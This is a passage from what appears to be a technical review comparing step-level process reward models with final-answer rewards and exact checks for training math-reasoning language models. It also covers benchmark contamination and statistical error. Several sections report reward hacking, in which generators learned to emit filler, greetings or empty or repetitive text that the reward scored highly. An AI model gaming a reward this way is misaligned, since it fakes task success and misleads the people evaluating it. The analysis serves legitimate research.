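The PRM outperformed the ORM in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Filtered fine-tuning added little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the generators' earlier training data, much of which came from a similar procedure. No PPO arm used an exact check against the answer key, even though the key was available. The results are good evidence that this PRM was a better reward than this ORM, but they don't show that either is needed when an answer key is available.

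The PRM's lead was larger in training than in ranking. When the same two reward models ranked solutions from the untrained Mistral generator, the PRM led by 0.9 points on both GSM8K and MATH-500. In training, its lead was 2.3 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. Rewards after each step may help PPO identify which parts of a solution to change, a benefit that ranking can't capture. To isolate this benefit, researchers could combine the PRM's step scores into one reward and give it only at the end of the solution.

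DeepSeekMath, which introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also compared step rewards with a single reward at the end. GRPO samples a group of solutions to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each solution's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, step rewards gave better results on both GSM8K and MATH. But both kinds of reward again came from learned models. The paper used an exact check only for filtered fine-tuning, which does not penalise wrong solutions.

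### PRMs against an exact check

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on PRM800K's human labels and tested it both as a ranker and as a reward for training the generator. Choosing among 1,024 solutions per problem, the PRM reached 62.6% on MATH, compared with 57.4% for majority voting. But when it supplied the reward in the usual form of reinforcement learning, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the generator's average over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training.

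They blame the way reinforcement learning adds up rewards. Usually the credit for a step is the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their method, called PURE, uses the lowest remaining reward instead, and gives no credit or blame to steps after the worst one. With invented scores for the garden solution, the two rules compare as follows:

| Step | PRM score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the minimum |
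|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The length is 6 metres. | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| 2. The fence is 6 × 3 = 18 metres. | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3. The answer is 18. | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Two harmless opening remarks, each scoring 0.9, would raise the credit at the start of the solution from 0.1 to 1.9 under the sum but leave it at −0.6 under the minimum. In the actual runs with the sum, the generator learned to write introductory thinking, which the PRM scored highly, without solving the problem. This is reward hacking, in which training raises the reward without improving the work. The credit rule is therefore also a confound, because researchers who used only the sum would have concluded that step-level training was disastrous.

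With the minimum, step-level training was competitive. Cheng and colleagues trained on about 8,000 MATH problems and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | PRM only | Exact check only | PRM, with exact checks on a tenth of problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

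The 49.3% is probably an error. The five scores printed beside it average 48.3%, which would make the PRM and the exact check level on that model. An earlier online report by Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) has the same scores and 49.3% average, so either the average or one of the scores is wrong in both. Without that one-point lead, the PRM is ahead on one starting model, level on another and slightly behind on the third.

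The arms also differed in learning rate, which was half as high for the PRM alone as for the exact check. Cheng and colleagues reported the best saved version of each model, which helped the PRM-only arm in particular because its accuracy with the Qwen2.5-Math models fell sharply around step 270 of 500, even as the PRM's rewards kept rising. Similar reward hacking occurred in every PRM-only experiment. The generators had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing, much like the empty responses in the example above. A developer without an answer key would find it harder to know when to stop training. The PRM also depended on PRM800K's many human labels, while the exact-check arm needed only 8,000 answers.

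The PRM needed only about 30% as many training steps as the exact check to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Combining both rewards did best on every starting model, although its 53.3% average on one model depends heavily on AMC23, a test of 40 competition problems. The combination scored 82.5% there, while the PRM and the exact check each scored 60%. Across the other four benchmarks, its average lead on that model is only about 0.6 points.

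An exact check can also reward the wrong behaviour. In one run that combined both rewards and doubled the PRM reward, the generator began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The check accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates.

A newer comparison favours the exact check more clearly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH with GRPO and tested several ways of using a PRM. The table gives the models' average scores over six benchmarks.

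| Reward | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| PRM's step scores, credited step by step | 21.7% | |
| Exact check, with the product only when all samples are wrong | 26.7% | |
| Exact check, with step-by-step credit only when all samples are wrong | 27.8% | 43.6% |

With the smaller model, the exact check beat both versions that relied on the PRM alone. Those two versions used the same PRM but scored nearly 12 points apart, which again shows how much results depend on how a study turns step scores into rewards. The PRM was the Qwen team's 7B model, which had scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for the PRM that Cheng and colleagues trained. The Qwen PRM was better at finding errors but did worse against an exact check, though the generators and training methods also differed.

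There is also direct evidence of reward hacking. Generators trained on the product scored an average of 0.51 from the PRM used in training but only 0.03 from *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM, which was not used in training. Generators trained with VeriGate, the combined method in the last row, scored 0.20 and 0.14. Both sets of responses were correct at nearly the same rate, under 2%.

VeriGate uses the PRM where an exact check provides no signal. GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns nothing from the reward if every solution in the group is wrong or every one is right. If each solution has probability $p$ of being right and the group has $G$ solutions, the chance of this is

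$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight samples in a group will be wrong 66% of the time, and the group then gives no training signal. Before training, all of the 1.5B model's samples were wrong for 45.6% of MATH problems.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang report average relative gains of about 20% and 12% over the exact check for the two model sizes. In percentage points, the improvements are 3.0 and 1.6. An improved version of GRPO that used only the exact check averaged 26.6% with the smaller model, 1.2 points below VeriGate. Most of VeriGate's gain over ordinary GRPO remains when the PRM gives one score per solution, so the main benefit seems to come from having some signal on hard problems rather than from crediting individual steps.

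### Step rewards from worked solutions

Palandye and colleagues found a much larger gap on GSM8K, where step rewards beat an exact check by 10 points when they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. They trained each arm only once and warn that the result is only indicative.

The step reward was based on the share of steps that matched the human-written solution, so it used information that the final-answer arm never had. Solutions to the test problems have 3.7 steps on average. If the training problems are similar, the step-level arm had several numbers to compare with for each problem, while the final-answer arm had one. A laboratory with written solutions could also fine-tune on them, which is a simpler use of the same information. Starting both arms from a model fine-tuned this way would show whether step rewards add anything further.

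Three further runs mixed the two rewards:

| Weight on step reward | Weight on final-answer reward | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

Accuracy mostly rises with the weight on the step reward, so chance is less likely to have produced the whole 10-point gap. But adding a little step reward to the final-answer reward lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. Palandye and colleagues attribute this drop to a conflict between the two signals, though it could also reflect variation of several points between runs. Repeated runs would distinguish these explanations.

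Palandye and colleagues call the figures final-answer accuracy but take them from a log entry for average reward on the test problems, so it is unclear what the figures measure. If the software calculated that entry with each arm's own reward, 63.73% would be a share of matching steps, and comparing it with 53.75% would be meaningless.

The paper's closer analysis of 45 test problems also casts doubt on whether step rewards raised accuracy by improving the reasoning, though the sample is small. Only 64% of the step-rewarded model's steps matched the written solutions, compared with 77% for the model trained on final answers and 79% for the untrained model. GPT-4o, used as a judge to help with the error analysis, flagged frequent contradictions in the step-rewarded model's solutions. Only 22% of those solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers.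 The abstract nevertheless credits step rewards with more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference.

### How much data each kind of supervision needs

If step-level training does work better, one possible reason is that final answers contain too little information to learn from efficiently. The theorem of Jia and colleagues limits how much this can explain. Their method takes solutions labelled only with a total reward and fits a function that assigns a reward to each step, so that the step rewards in each solution add up as closely as possible to its total. For example, if a solution with steps A and B has a total of 1 and one with steps A and C has a total of 0, B must be worth 1 more than C. The method then trains a policy using these estimates as step rewards.

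With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy $\pi$ is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ is the number of labelled solutions and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The coverage factor $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes a given step in a given state to how often the data-generating policy does. Standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on coverage in the same way, so final-answer supervision is statistically no harder than step-level supervision, up to polynomial factors in $H$.

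The theorem assumes that one policy produced all the solutions in advance and that they are independent of each other. It also assumes that the total reward is the sum of the step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates. Coverage must also be bounded for the guarantee to be useful.

Large practical gaps are still possible. The bound allows the data requirement to grow with $H^3$, although the actual requirement may be far smaller. The theorem also concerns a method that finds the best-fitting reward function, while PPO and GRPO learn by trial and error from their own samples. When every sample is wrong, GRPO gets no signal from the answers, even if a larger dataset would be informative. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed gaps probably come from such algorithmic limitations. They leave data collected during training, which PPO and GRPO use, to future work.

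Coverage is a particular problem for language models. Suppose each of ten steps has two options, the data contain random choices, and the policy being evaluated always takes the first option. If different routes can lead to the same state, $C$ may be only 2. In a language model, the state includes all the text so far, so the tenth state records every earlier choice and $C$ is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem for models that treat each token as a step. A large $C$ weakens the guarantees for both kinds of supervision, so the theorem may be of little use for estimating how much data either needs in practice.

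They also prove a result about turning final answers into step rewards. Monte Carlo labels estimate the value of a step, which is the chance that a completing model reaches the right answer from there. Using values as rewards can favour the wrong policy. An alternative is the advantage, which is how much a step changes that chance. Setlur and colleagues have used it as a reward in practice. Suppose a rough method gives the right answer two-thirds of the time, and a rigorous method always works when carried out correctly. The completing model always gets the second step of the rigorous method wrong, so it normally uses the rough one.

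| Method | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 | Sum of values | Sum of advantages | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Rigorous, done correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

Summing values gives the rough method a higher total. Summing advantages puts the rigorous method ahead by 1/3, which is the true difference, because advantages add up to the final result minus the starting value. Jia and colleagues prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards preserves the best policy. *Math-Shepherd* trained its generators with a PRM that predicts something close to values, and its PRM still beat its ORM, so this problem doesn't always outweigh the benefits of step rewards.

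Guo (2026) argues in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Hong Kong, that learning to verify solutions of $n$ steps takes more examples with final-answer labels than with step labels, by a factor that grows like $n/\ln n$. This expression is about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. The result requires that some of the possible generators produce the same distribution of final answers through different intermediate steps. Otherwise, the two kinds of label are equally efficient up to a constant factor.

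Guo points out that this is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, since $n/\ln n$ is less than $n$ and so within a polynomial factor. Guo's learner produces a verifier, while theirs produces a policy, so even a correct proof of the separation would not show that a generator trained with step rewards needs fewer samples. Guo says the saving carries over to reinforcement learning, but supports this with an analogy between step rewards and step labels rather than a separate theorem.

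The separation also doesn't follow from the two bounds that Guo combines to obtain it. For $T$ training examples and a constant $d$ that measures the complexity of the task, they are

$$\text{error with step labels} \le \frac{d\,n\ln(T/n)}{T}, \qquad \text{error with final-answer labels} \ge \frac{d\,n\ln T}{T}$$

These differ only in their logarithms. With 20 steps and 10,000 step-labelled examples, they are equal at about 15,500 answer-labelled examples, so the ratio of answer-labelled to step-labelled examples is 1.6 instead of 6.7.

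Guo's experiment is better evidence than the stated bounds that step labels reduce the number of examples needed. Reducing a verifier's error on MATH to 15% took 4.8 ± 0.3 times as many examples with final-answer labels as with step labels. The formula predicts a ratio of 5.4 for solutions of the same average length, or about 4.1 after correcting for errors in the step labels.

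## Benchmark contamination, test subsets and sampling error

Many of the MATH results described so far come from the same 500 test problems. Lightman and colleagues created this set, now known as MATH-500, while collecting step labels on several solutions to each problem. They worried that their reward models would overfit MATH's 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set. They kept the other 500, chosen at random, for testing. These 500 have about the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels as the full test set.

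PRM800K includes labelled solutions to problems that other researchers may still use for testing. Training a PRM on all of PRM800K may expose it to up to 90% of the problems in the full MATH test set. In a hypothetical example, a PRM leads an ORM by 2 points on new problems and by 7 on problems whose labelled solutions it trained on. If the ORM trained only on MATH's original training set, the PRM would lead by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.5 points on the full test set, but by 2 points on MATH-500.

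Several teams have avoided this leak. *ProcessBench* removed PRM800K samples that shared a problem with its benchmark, then trained a PRM on the rest. Zhang and colleagues also removed overlaps with their test set, which left about 265,000 samples. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* used a fifth of PRM800K and tested on MATH-500, which shares no problems with it. *Math-Shepherd* sampled its training solutions from the original training problems, so it could safely use all 5,000 test problems in its reinforcement-learning experiments.

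Separate training and test sets can still contain nearly the same problems. *Concise-9B* (2026), which trains a model to reason more briefly, screened its test sets against its training data, then searched again for shared runs of eight words and matching openings. The second search flagged another 465 problems. Most were either MATH test problems that nearly duplicated training problems or multiple-choice questions derived from an older benchmark.

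### Contamination that affects both arms

Test problems can also leak into a model's pretraining data. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that some MATH problems probably appear in their models' pretraining data, since people discuss them online. They removed matching text from their extra mathematical training data, but could not rule out rephrased problems. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read. They also argue that contamination should affect every method similarly and leave the comparisons mostly intact.

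But contamination can change the size of a gap even when it affects both arms equally. Let $c$ be the share of test problems that the models have memorised, and suppose both arms always get these right. If the true gap on other problems is $\Delta$, then

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-c)\,\Delta$$

This can happen in best-of-N when the generator has memorised a problem. Nearly all its solutions are then right, so the choice of reward model hardly matters. Here is an invented case with $c$ = 30%:

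| | ORM | PRM | Gap | Share of the ORM's errors that the PRM removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New problems | 66.0% | 72.0% | 6.0 points | 18% |
| Memorised problems | 100% | 100% | 0 points | |
| Whole test set | 76.2% | 80.4% | 4.2 points | 18% |

Contamination of this kind can shrink the measured advantage of process supervision but can't create or reverse it. The share of errors removed stays the same because the models make no errors on the memorised problems. This share is therefore a better measure than percentage points for comparing results from test sets with different amounts of contamination.

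*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain the modest gains from its methods on MATH and GSM8K. On its test for memorised GSM8K problems, Falcon3-3B-Instruct scored 78.1%, against 1.3% for a reference model, Pythia-1.4B. Every model scored 0.0% on a version with the same wording but redefined arithmetic operators. The paper concludes that models solved many of the original problems from memory, which weakened the measured effect of its methods. This is plausible, but problems that a model could already solve without help would also weaken the measured effect.

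### Contamination that favours one arm

The two arms may also do unequally well on memorised problems. If $\Delta_m$ is the gap on those problems,

$$\text{measured gap} = (1-c)\,\Delta + c\,\Delta_m$$

One possible cause is that the reward model has memorized test answers. If a test problem and its answer were in the backbone's pretraining data, an ORM can score a solution by comparing its last line with the memorized answer. Memorization probably helps a PRM trained on human labels less, because most step labels don't depend on the final answer.

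For example, suppose the reward models have memorised the answers to 20% of the problems, but the generator has not, so it still produces some wrong solutions. The ORM picks a right answer for 95% of these problems and the PRM for 80%. If the PRM leads by 6 points on the other problems, the measured gap is 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 15 = 1.8 points. If the reward models had memorised 30% of the answers, the ORM would appear slightly better. The bias would favour the PRM instead if only its backbone had seen the test problems.

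OpenAI's main comparison is fairly well protected against contamination, since the generator and both reward models came from the same pretrained GPT-4. Lightman and colleagues add that their PRM regularly found correct solutions to problems the generator solved only a few percent of the time, which suggests that the generator had not memorised those solutions. This is weaker evidence about the reward models, because recognising an answer may be easier than producing it.

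### How much of MATH-500 have models memorised?

OpenAI's argument dates from 2023, and newer models have had more opportunity to see these problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest exactly:

| Test set | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
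| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AMC, like AIME, is an American high-school competition. A model may reproduce a question without being able to answer it, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set, the figures were 2.0% and 1.0%, respectively. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in the later Qwen3 models.

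*DCR* (2025), which proposes an index of contamination, gives Qwen2.5-7B a score of 36.1% on GSM8K before any deliberate exposure to test data. Such an index can't be used as $c$, but the score also suggests that the model's training data included some GSM8K problems.

This matters because much recent work on PRMs, including that of Zhang and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and *VeriGate*, uses Qwen models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* includes a careful statement about overlap in its training data, but it doesn't cover its Qwen3 backbone's pretraining data.

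If $c$ were one half, a measured gap of 1 point on MATH-500 would correspond to 2 points on new problems. The results from Zhang and colleagues loosely fit this. Their 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on four sets of step labels differed by at most 1.1 points on MATH, but by 5.1 points on Minerva Math, which the Qwen models seem not to have memorised. However, Minerva Math is also harder and much smaller, so both real differences and chance variation should be larger there.

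Reinforcement learning data can also introduce contamination. In *A Model Can Help Itself*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) flagged 67 of the 500 MATH-500 problems (13.4%) as overlapping with DeepScaleR, a public set of training problems, and none as overlapping with another set, OpenThoughts-Math. If both arms of a comparison train on the same problems, they share this exposure, but it could still favour whichever reward makes answers easier to memorise.

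### When random rewards seem to work

Wu and colleagues also showed how test contamination can distort a comparison of rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 0 or 1 chosen at random, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose noticeably. The same training barely improved a Llama model's accuracy or lowered it. Much of Qwen's gain came from adapting to the chat format, which had considerably lowered the untrained model's accuracy.

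Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on new, program-generated arithmetic expressions. Accurate rewards improved the model steadily, while random rewards produced unstable training and no reliable gain. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve memorised answers. The evidence for memorisation is strong, but the second experiment also tested long calculations instead of varied competition problems, and its accurate reward gave partial credit for close answers.

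When step-level and final-answer rewards are compared on MATH-500, part of each arm's gain may not depend on the feedback. Suppose random rewards would add 10 points, accurate final-answer rewards 14 and accurate step rewards 16. Gains of 14 and 16 points look similar, but subtracting the 10 points leaves 4 that depend on the feedback with final-answer rewards and 6 with step rewards, which is 50% more. Researchers could measure this difference by including an arm trained with random rewards.

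### OpenAI's check on fresh exams

Lightman and colleagues tested their large reward models on recent exams that came out after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. The questions were from Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for college credit, and from two AMC competitions.

| Exam | Questions | Majority voting | ORM | PRM | PRM's lead over ORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
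| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% | 17.8 points |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% | 11.1 points |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% | 8.9 points |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% | 4.1 points |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 9.1 points |

The paper's text lists 224 questions, but the table rows add up to 234. The overall scores for the PRM and majority voting are also consistent with 234.

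These results make it unlikely that contamination alone produced the PRM's lead on MATH. They are less useful for estimating how much contamination changed that lead, because the exams also differ from MATH in subject and style. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams, so the large gaps there partly reflect the ORM's poor performance on unfamiliar questions. The AMC problems are the closest match to MATH, and the PRM's lead on them was 4.1 points, compared with 5.8 on MATH-500, but 84 AMC problems are too few to draw much from that difference.

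*Math-Shepherd* includes a smaller check of this kind, on a Hungarian national exam with 33 questions worth 100 marks in total. The PRM scored 9 marks more than the ORM, which is equivalent to about three questions.

Later models may also train on an exam that was new to earlier ones, so researchers need new questions for each generation of models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, could complete many of the AMC problems that Wu and colleagues tried. Removing known overlaps can leave few problems to test on. After the *Concise-9B* researchers removed duplicates and overlaps with their training data, only 21 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and 19 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems remained.

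### Easy and hard problems

The choice of problems matters even without contamination, because a test can distinguish between reward models only on problems where the generator produces both correct and incorrect solutions. GSM8K no longer distinguishes between them when the generator is strong. In Zhang and colleagues' best-of-8 tests with the 7B generator, majority voting was right on 96.7% of GSM8K problems, and at least one solution was right on 98.1%. Even a perfect reward model could therefore beat voting by only 1.4 points, or about 18 problems. The PRMs they trained on four different sets of step labels all scored 96.9% or 97.0%. On MATH, a perfect reward model could have beaten voting by 4.9 points.

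This ceiling doesn't explain the near tie that Uesato and colleagues found on GSM8K in 2022. Their ORM still got 14.8% of the problems wrong, so a better reward model could have scored higher.

GSM8K being easy doesn't seem to explain the near tie either, since OpenAI's PRM led in all five difficulty quintiles of MATH-500, with difficulty measured by how often its generator solved each problem. Each quintile has only 100 problems, so the gap in any one is uncertain, but a lead in all five is reasonable evidence that the advantage isn't limited to hard problems.

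The same breakdown provides some evidence about contamination. Problems that the generator has memorised should mostly be ones it solves easily. The PRM also led on the hardest fifth of problems, which the generator seldom solves, so memorisation by the generator is unlikely to explain the lead.

### How large a gap chance can produce

A test set is a sample of the problems that researchers could have used, and another sample would give a different gap. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. If two reward models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ problems, and we treat the two results as independent, it is

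$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

As a rule of thumb, a gap has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With solutions from DeepSeek-67B, *Math-Shepherd*'s ORM scored 45.3% on MATH-500 and its PRM scored 47.0%. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.453 \times 0.547 + 0.470 \times 0.530}{500}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points, nearly twice the gap of 1.7. The same calculation for other comparisons gives:

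| Comparison | Problems | PRM's lead | Standard error | Lead divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues, MATH-500 | 500 | 5.8 points | 2.7 points | 2.1 |
| Lightman and colleagues, fresh exams | 234 | 9.1 points | 4.3 points | 2.1 |
| Lightman and colleagues, AMC only | 84 | 4.1 points | 7.7 points | 0.5 |
| Uesato and colleagues, GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 0.5 |
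| Uesato and colleagues, MATH pre-algebra | 633 | −2.3 points | 2.7 points | −0.9 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, LLaMA2-70B, GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.4 points | 1.0 points | 1.4 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, LLaMA2-70B, MATH-500 | 500 | 4.1 points | 3.1 points | 1.3 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, LLemma-34B, MATH-500 | 500 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points | 0.7 |
| *Math-Shepherd*, DeepSeek-67B, MATH-500 | 500 | 1.7 points | 3.2 points | 0.5 |

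OpenAI's main gap probably isn't due to chance in the choice of problems, but its size is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.5 to 11.1 points. DeepMind's near tie is consistent with anything from a 2-point lead for the ORM to a 3.4-point lead for the PRM. The two results therefore don't clearly conflict. If the PRM's true advantage were 3 points in both settings, neither result would be surprising.

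The *Math-Shepherd* scores are averages over three sets of samples, so the formula slightly overstates their uncertainty. Averaging reduces the random error from sampling solutions but not from choosing the 500 problems. The PRM led with all three generators on MATH-500, but these results aren't independent because they share the same problems and reward models. Any quirk of the 500 problems that favours PRMs would also affect OpenAI's result.

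Testing on more problems reduces sampling error considerably. In *Math-Shepherd*'s reinforcement-learning experiments, the Mistral generator trained with the PRM also led by 1.7 points on all 5,000 MATH test problems, with a standard error of only 0.9 points. For a 1.7-point gap to be twice its standard error at accuracies near 45%, researchers would need about 6,900 problems, more than the whole MATH test set. For DeepMind's 0.7-point gap, they would need about 20,000.

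Scores on small competition sets have large sampling errors. In *ScalePRM* (2025), with one attempt per problem, the generator trained with an exact answer check solved 8 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (26.7%), and the one trained with the better of two PRM rewards solved 9 (30.0%). The standard error of this 3.3-point difference is 11.6 points. Standard errors are also large when people have to read the solutions. DeepMind's 0.9-point gap in trace error has a standard error of about 1.9 points, before counting disagreements between raters.

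### Comparing the models problem by problem

The standard errors above are usually too large, because both reward models face the same problems. If a sample of problems happens to be easy, both scores rise and most of the effect cancels out of the gap. A paired test accounts for this by looking only at the problems on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Let $n_P$ be the number that only the PRM gets right and $n_O$ the number that only the ORM gets right. Then

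$$\text{gap} = \frac{n_P - n_O}{n}, \qquad SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{n_P + n_O - \frac{(n_P-n_O)^2}{n}}$$

In OpenAI's comparison, the PRM got 391 of 500 problems right and the ORM 362. These totals fit many patterns of agreement, including this invented one:

| | ORM right | ORM wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PRM right | 341 | 50 |
| PRM wrong | 21 | 88 |

The gap is still 29 problems, or 5.8 points, but the paired standard error is 1.7 points instead of 2.7. The gap is therefore 3.5 times its standard error, which is much stronger evidence of a difference between the models. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 187 problems instead of 71, and pairing would leave the standard error at 2.7 points.

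Even with a paired comparison, the smaller gaps may be less than two standard errors. The 1.7 points in *Math-Shepherd* amount to eight or nine problems. For a lead of nine to reach two standard errors, there could be no more than about 20 problems of the 500 that only one of the two models got right. Reward models that each choose one of 256 solutions probably differ more often than that. DeepMind's gap of 0.7 points is also about nine problems, but its models plausibly seldom differed, because the PRM started from the ORM's weights and both used weighted voting over the same generator's samples. If the PRM alone was right on 24 problems and the ORM alone on 15, the standard error would fall from 1.4 points to 0.5, and the gap would still be less than two standard errors.

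A paired test needs a record of whether each model got each problem right, not just two overall percentages. When a score combines several runs or samples, researchers can average each model's results on each problem and analyse the differences. Li and colleagues do this with a paired bootstrap. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original problems, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap between the models. They repeat this many times, and the middle 95% of these gaps form a confidence interval. Their self-training method raised the average score of eight of nine starting models, but the interval excluded zero for only two of them.

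For its main comparison, OpenAI released up to 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems, with the scores from both reward models, so anyone can work out which problems each model got right. The variation shown on OpenAI's graph comes from drawing different subsets of the solutions while keeping the same 500 problems, so it does not measure uncertainty due to the choice of problems.

Neither kind of standard error covers variation between training runs. A PRM trained again with another random seed might score a point higher or lower on the same problems. Li and colleagues report this variation separately from the bootstrap. For one model, three runs that differed only in the order of the training data had a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If a PRM and an ORM each varied by that much, the gap between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is more than DeepMind's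 gap.
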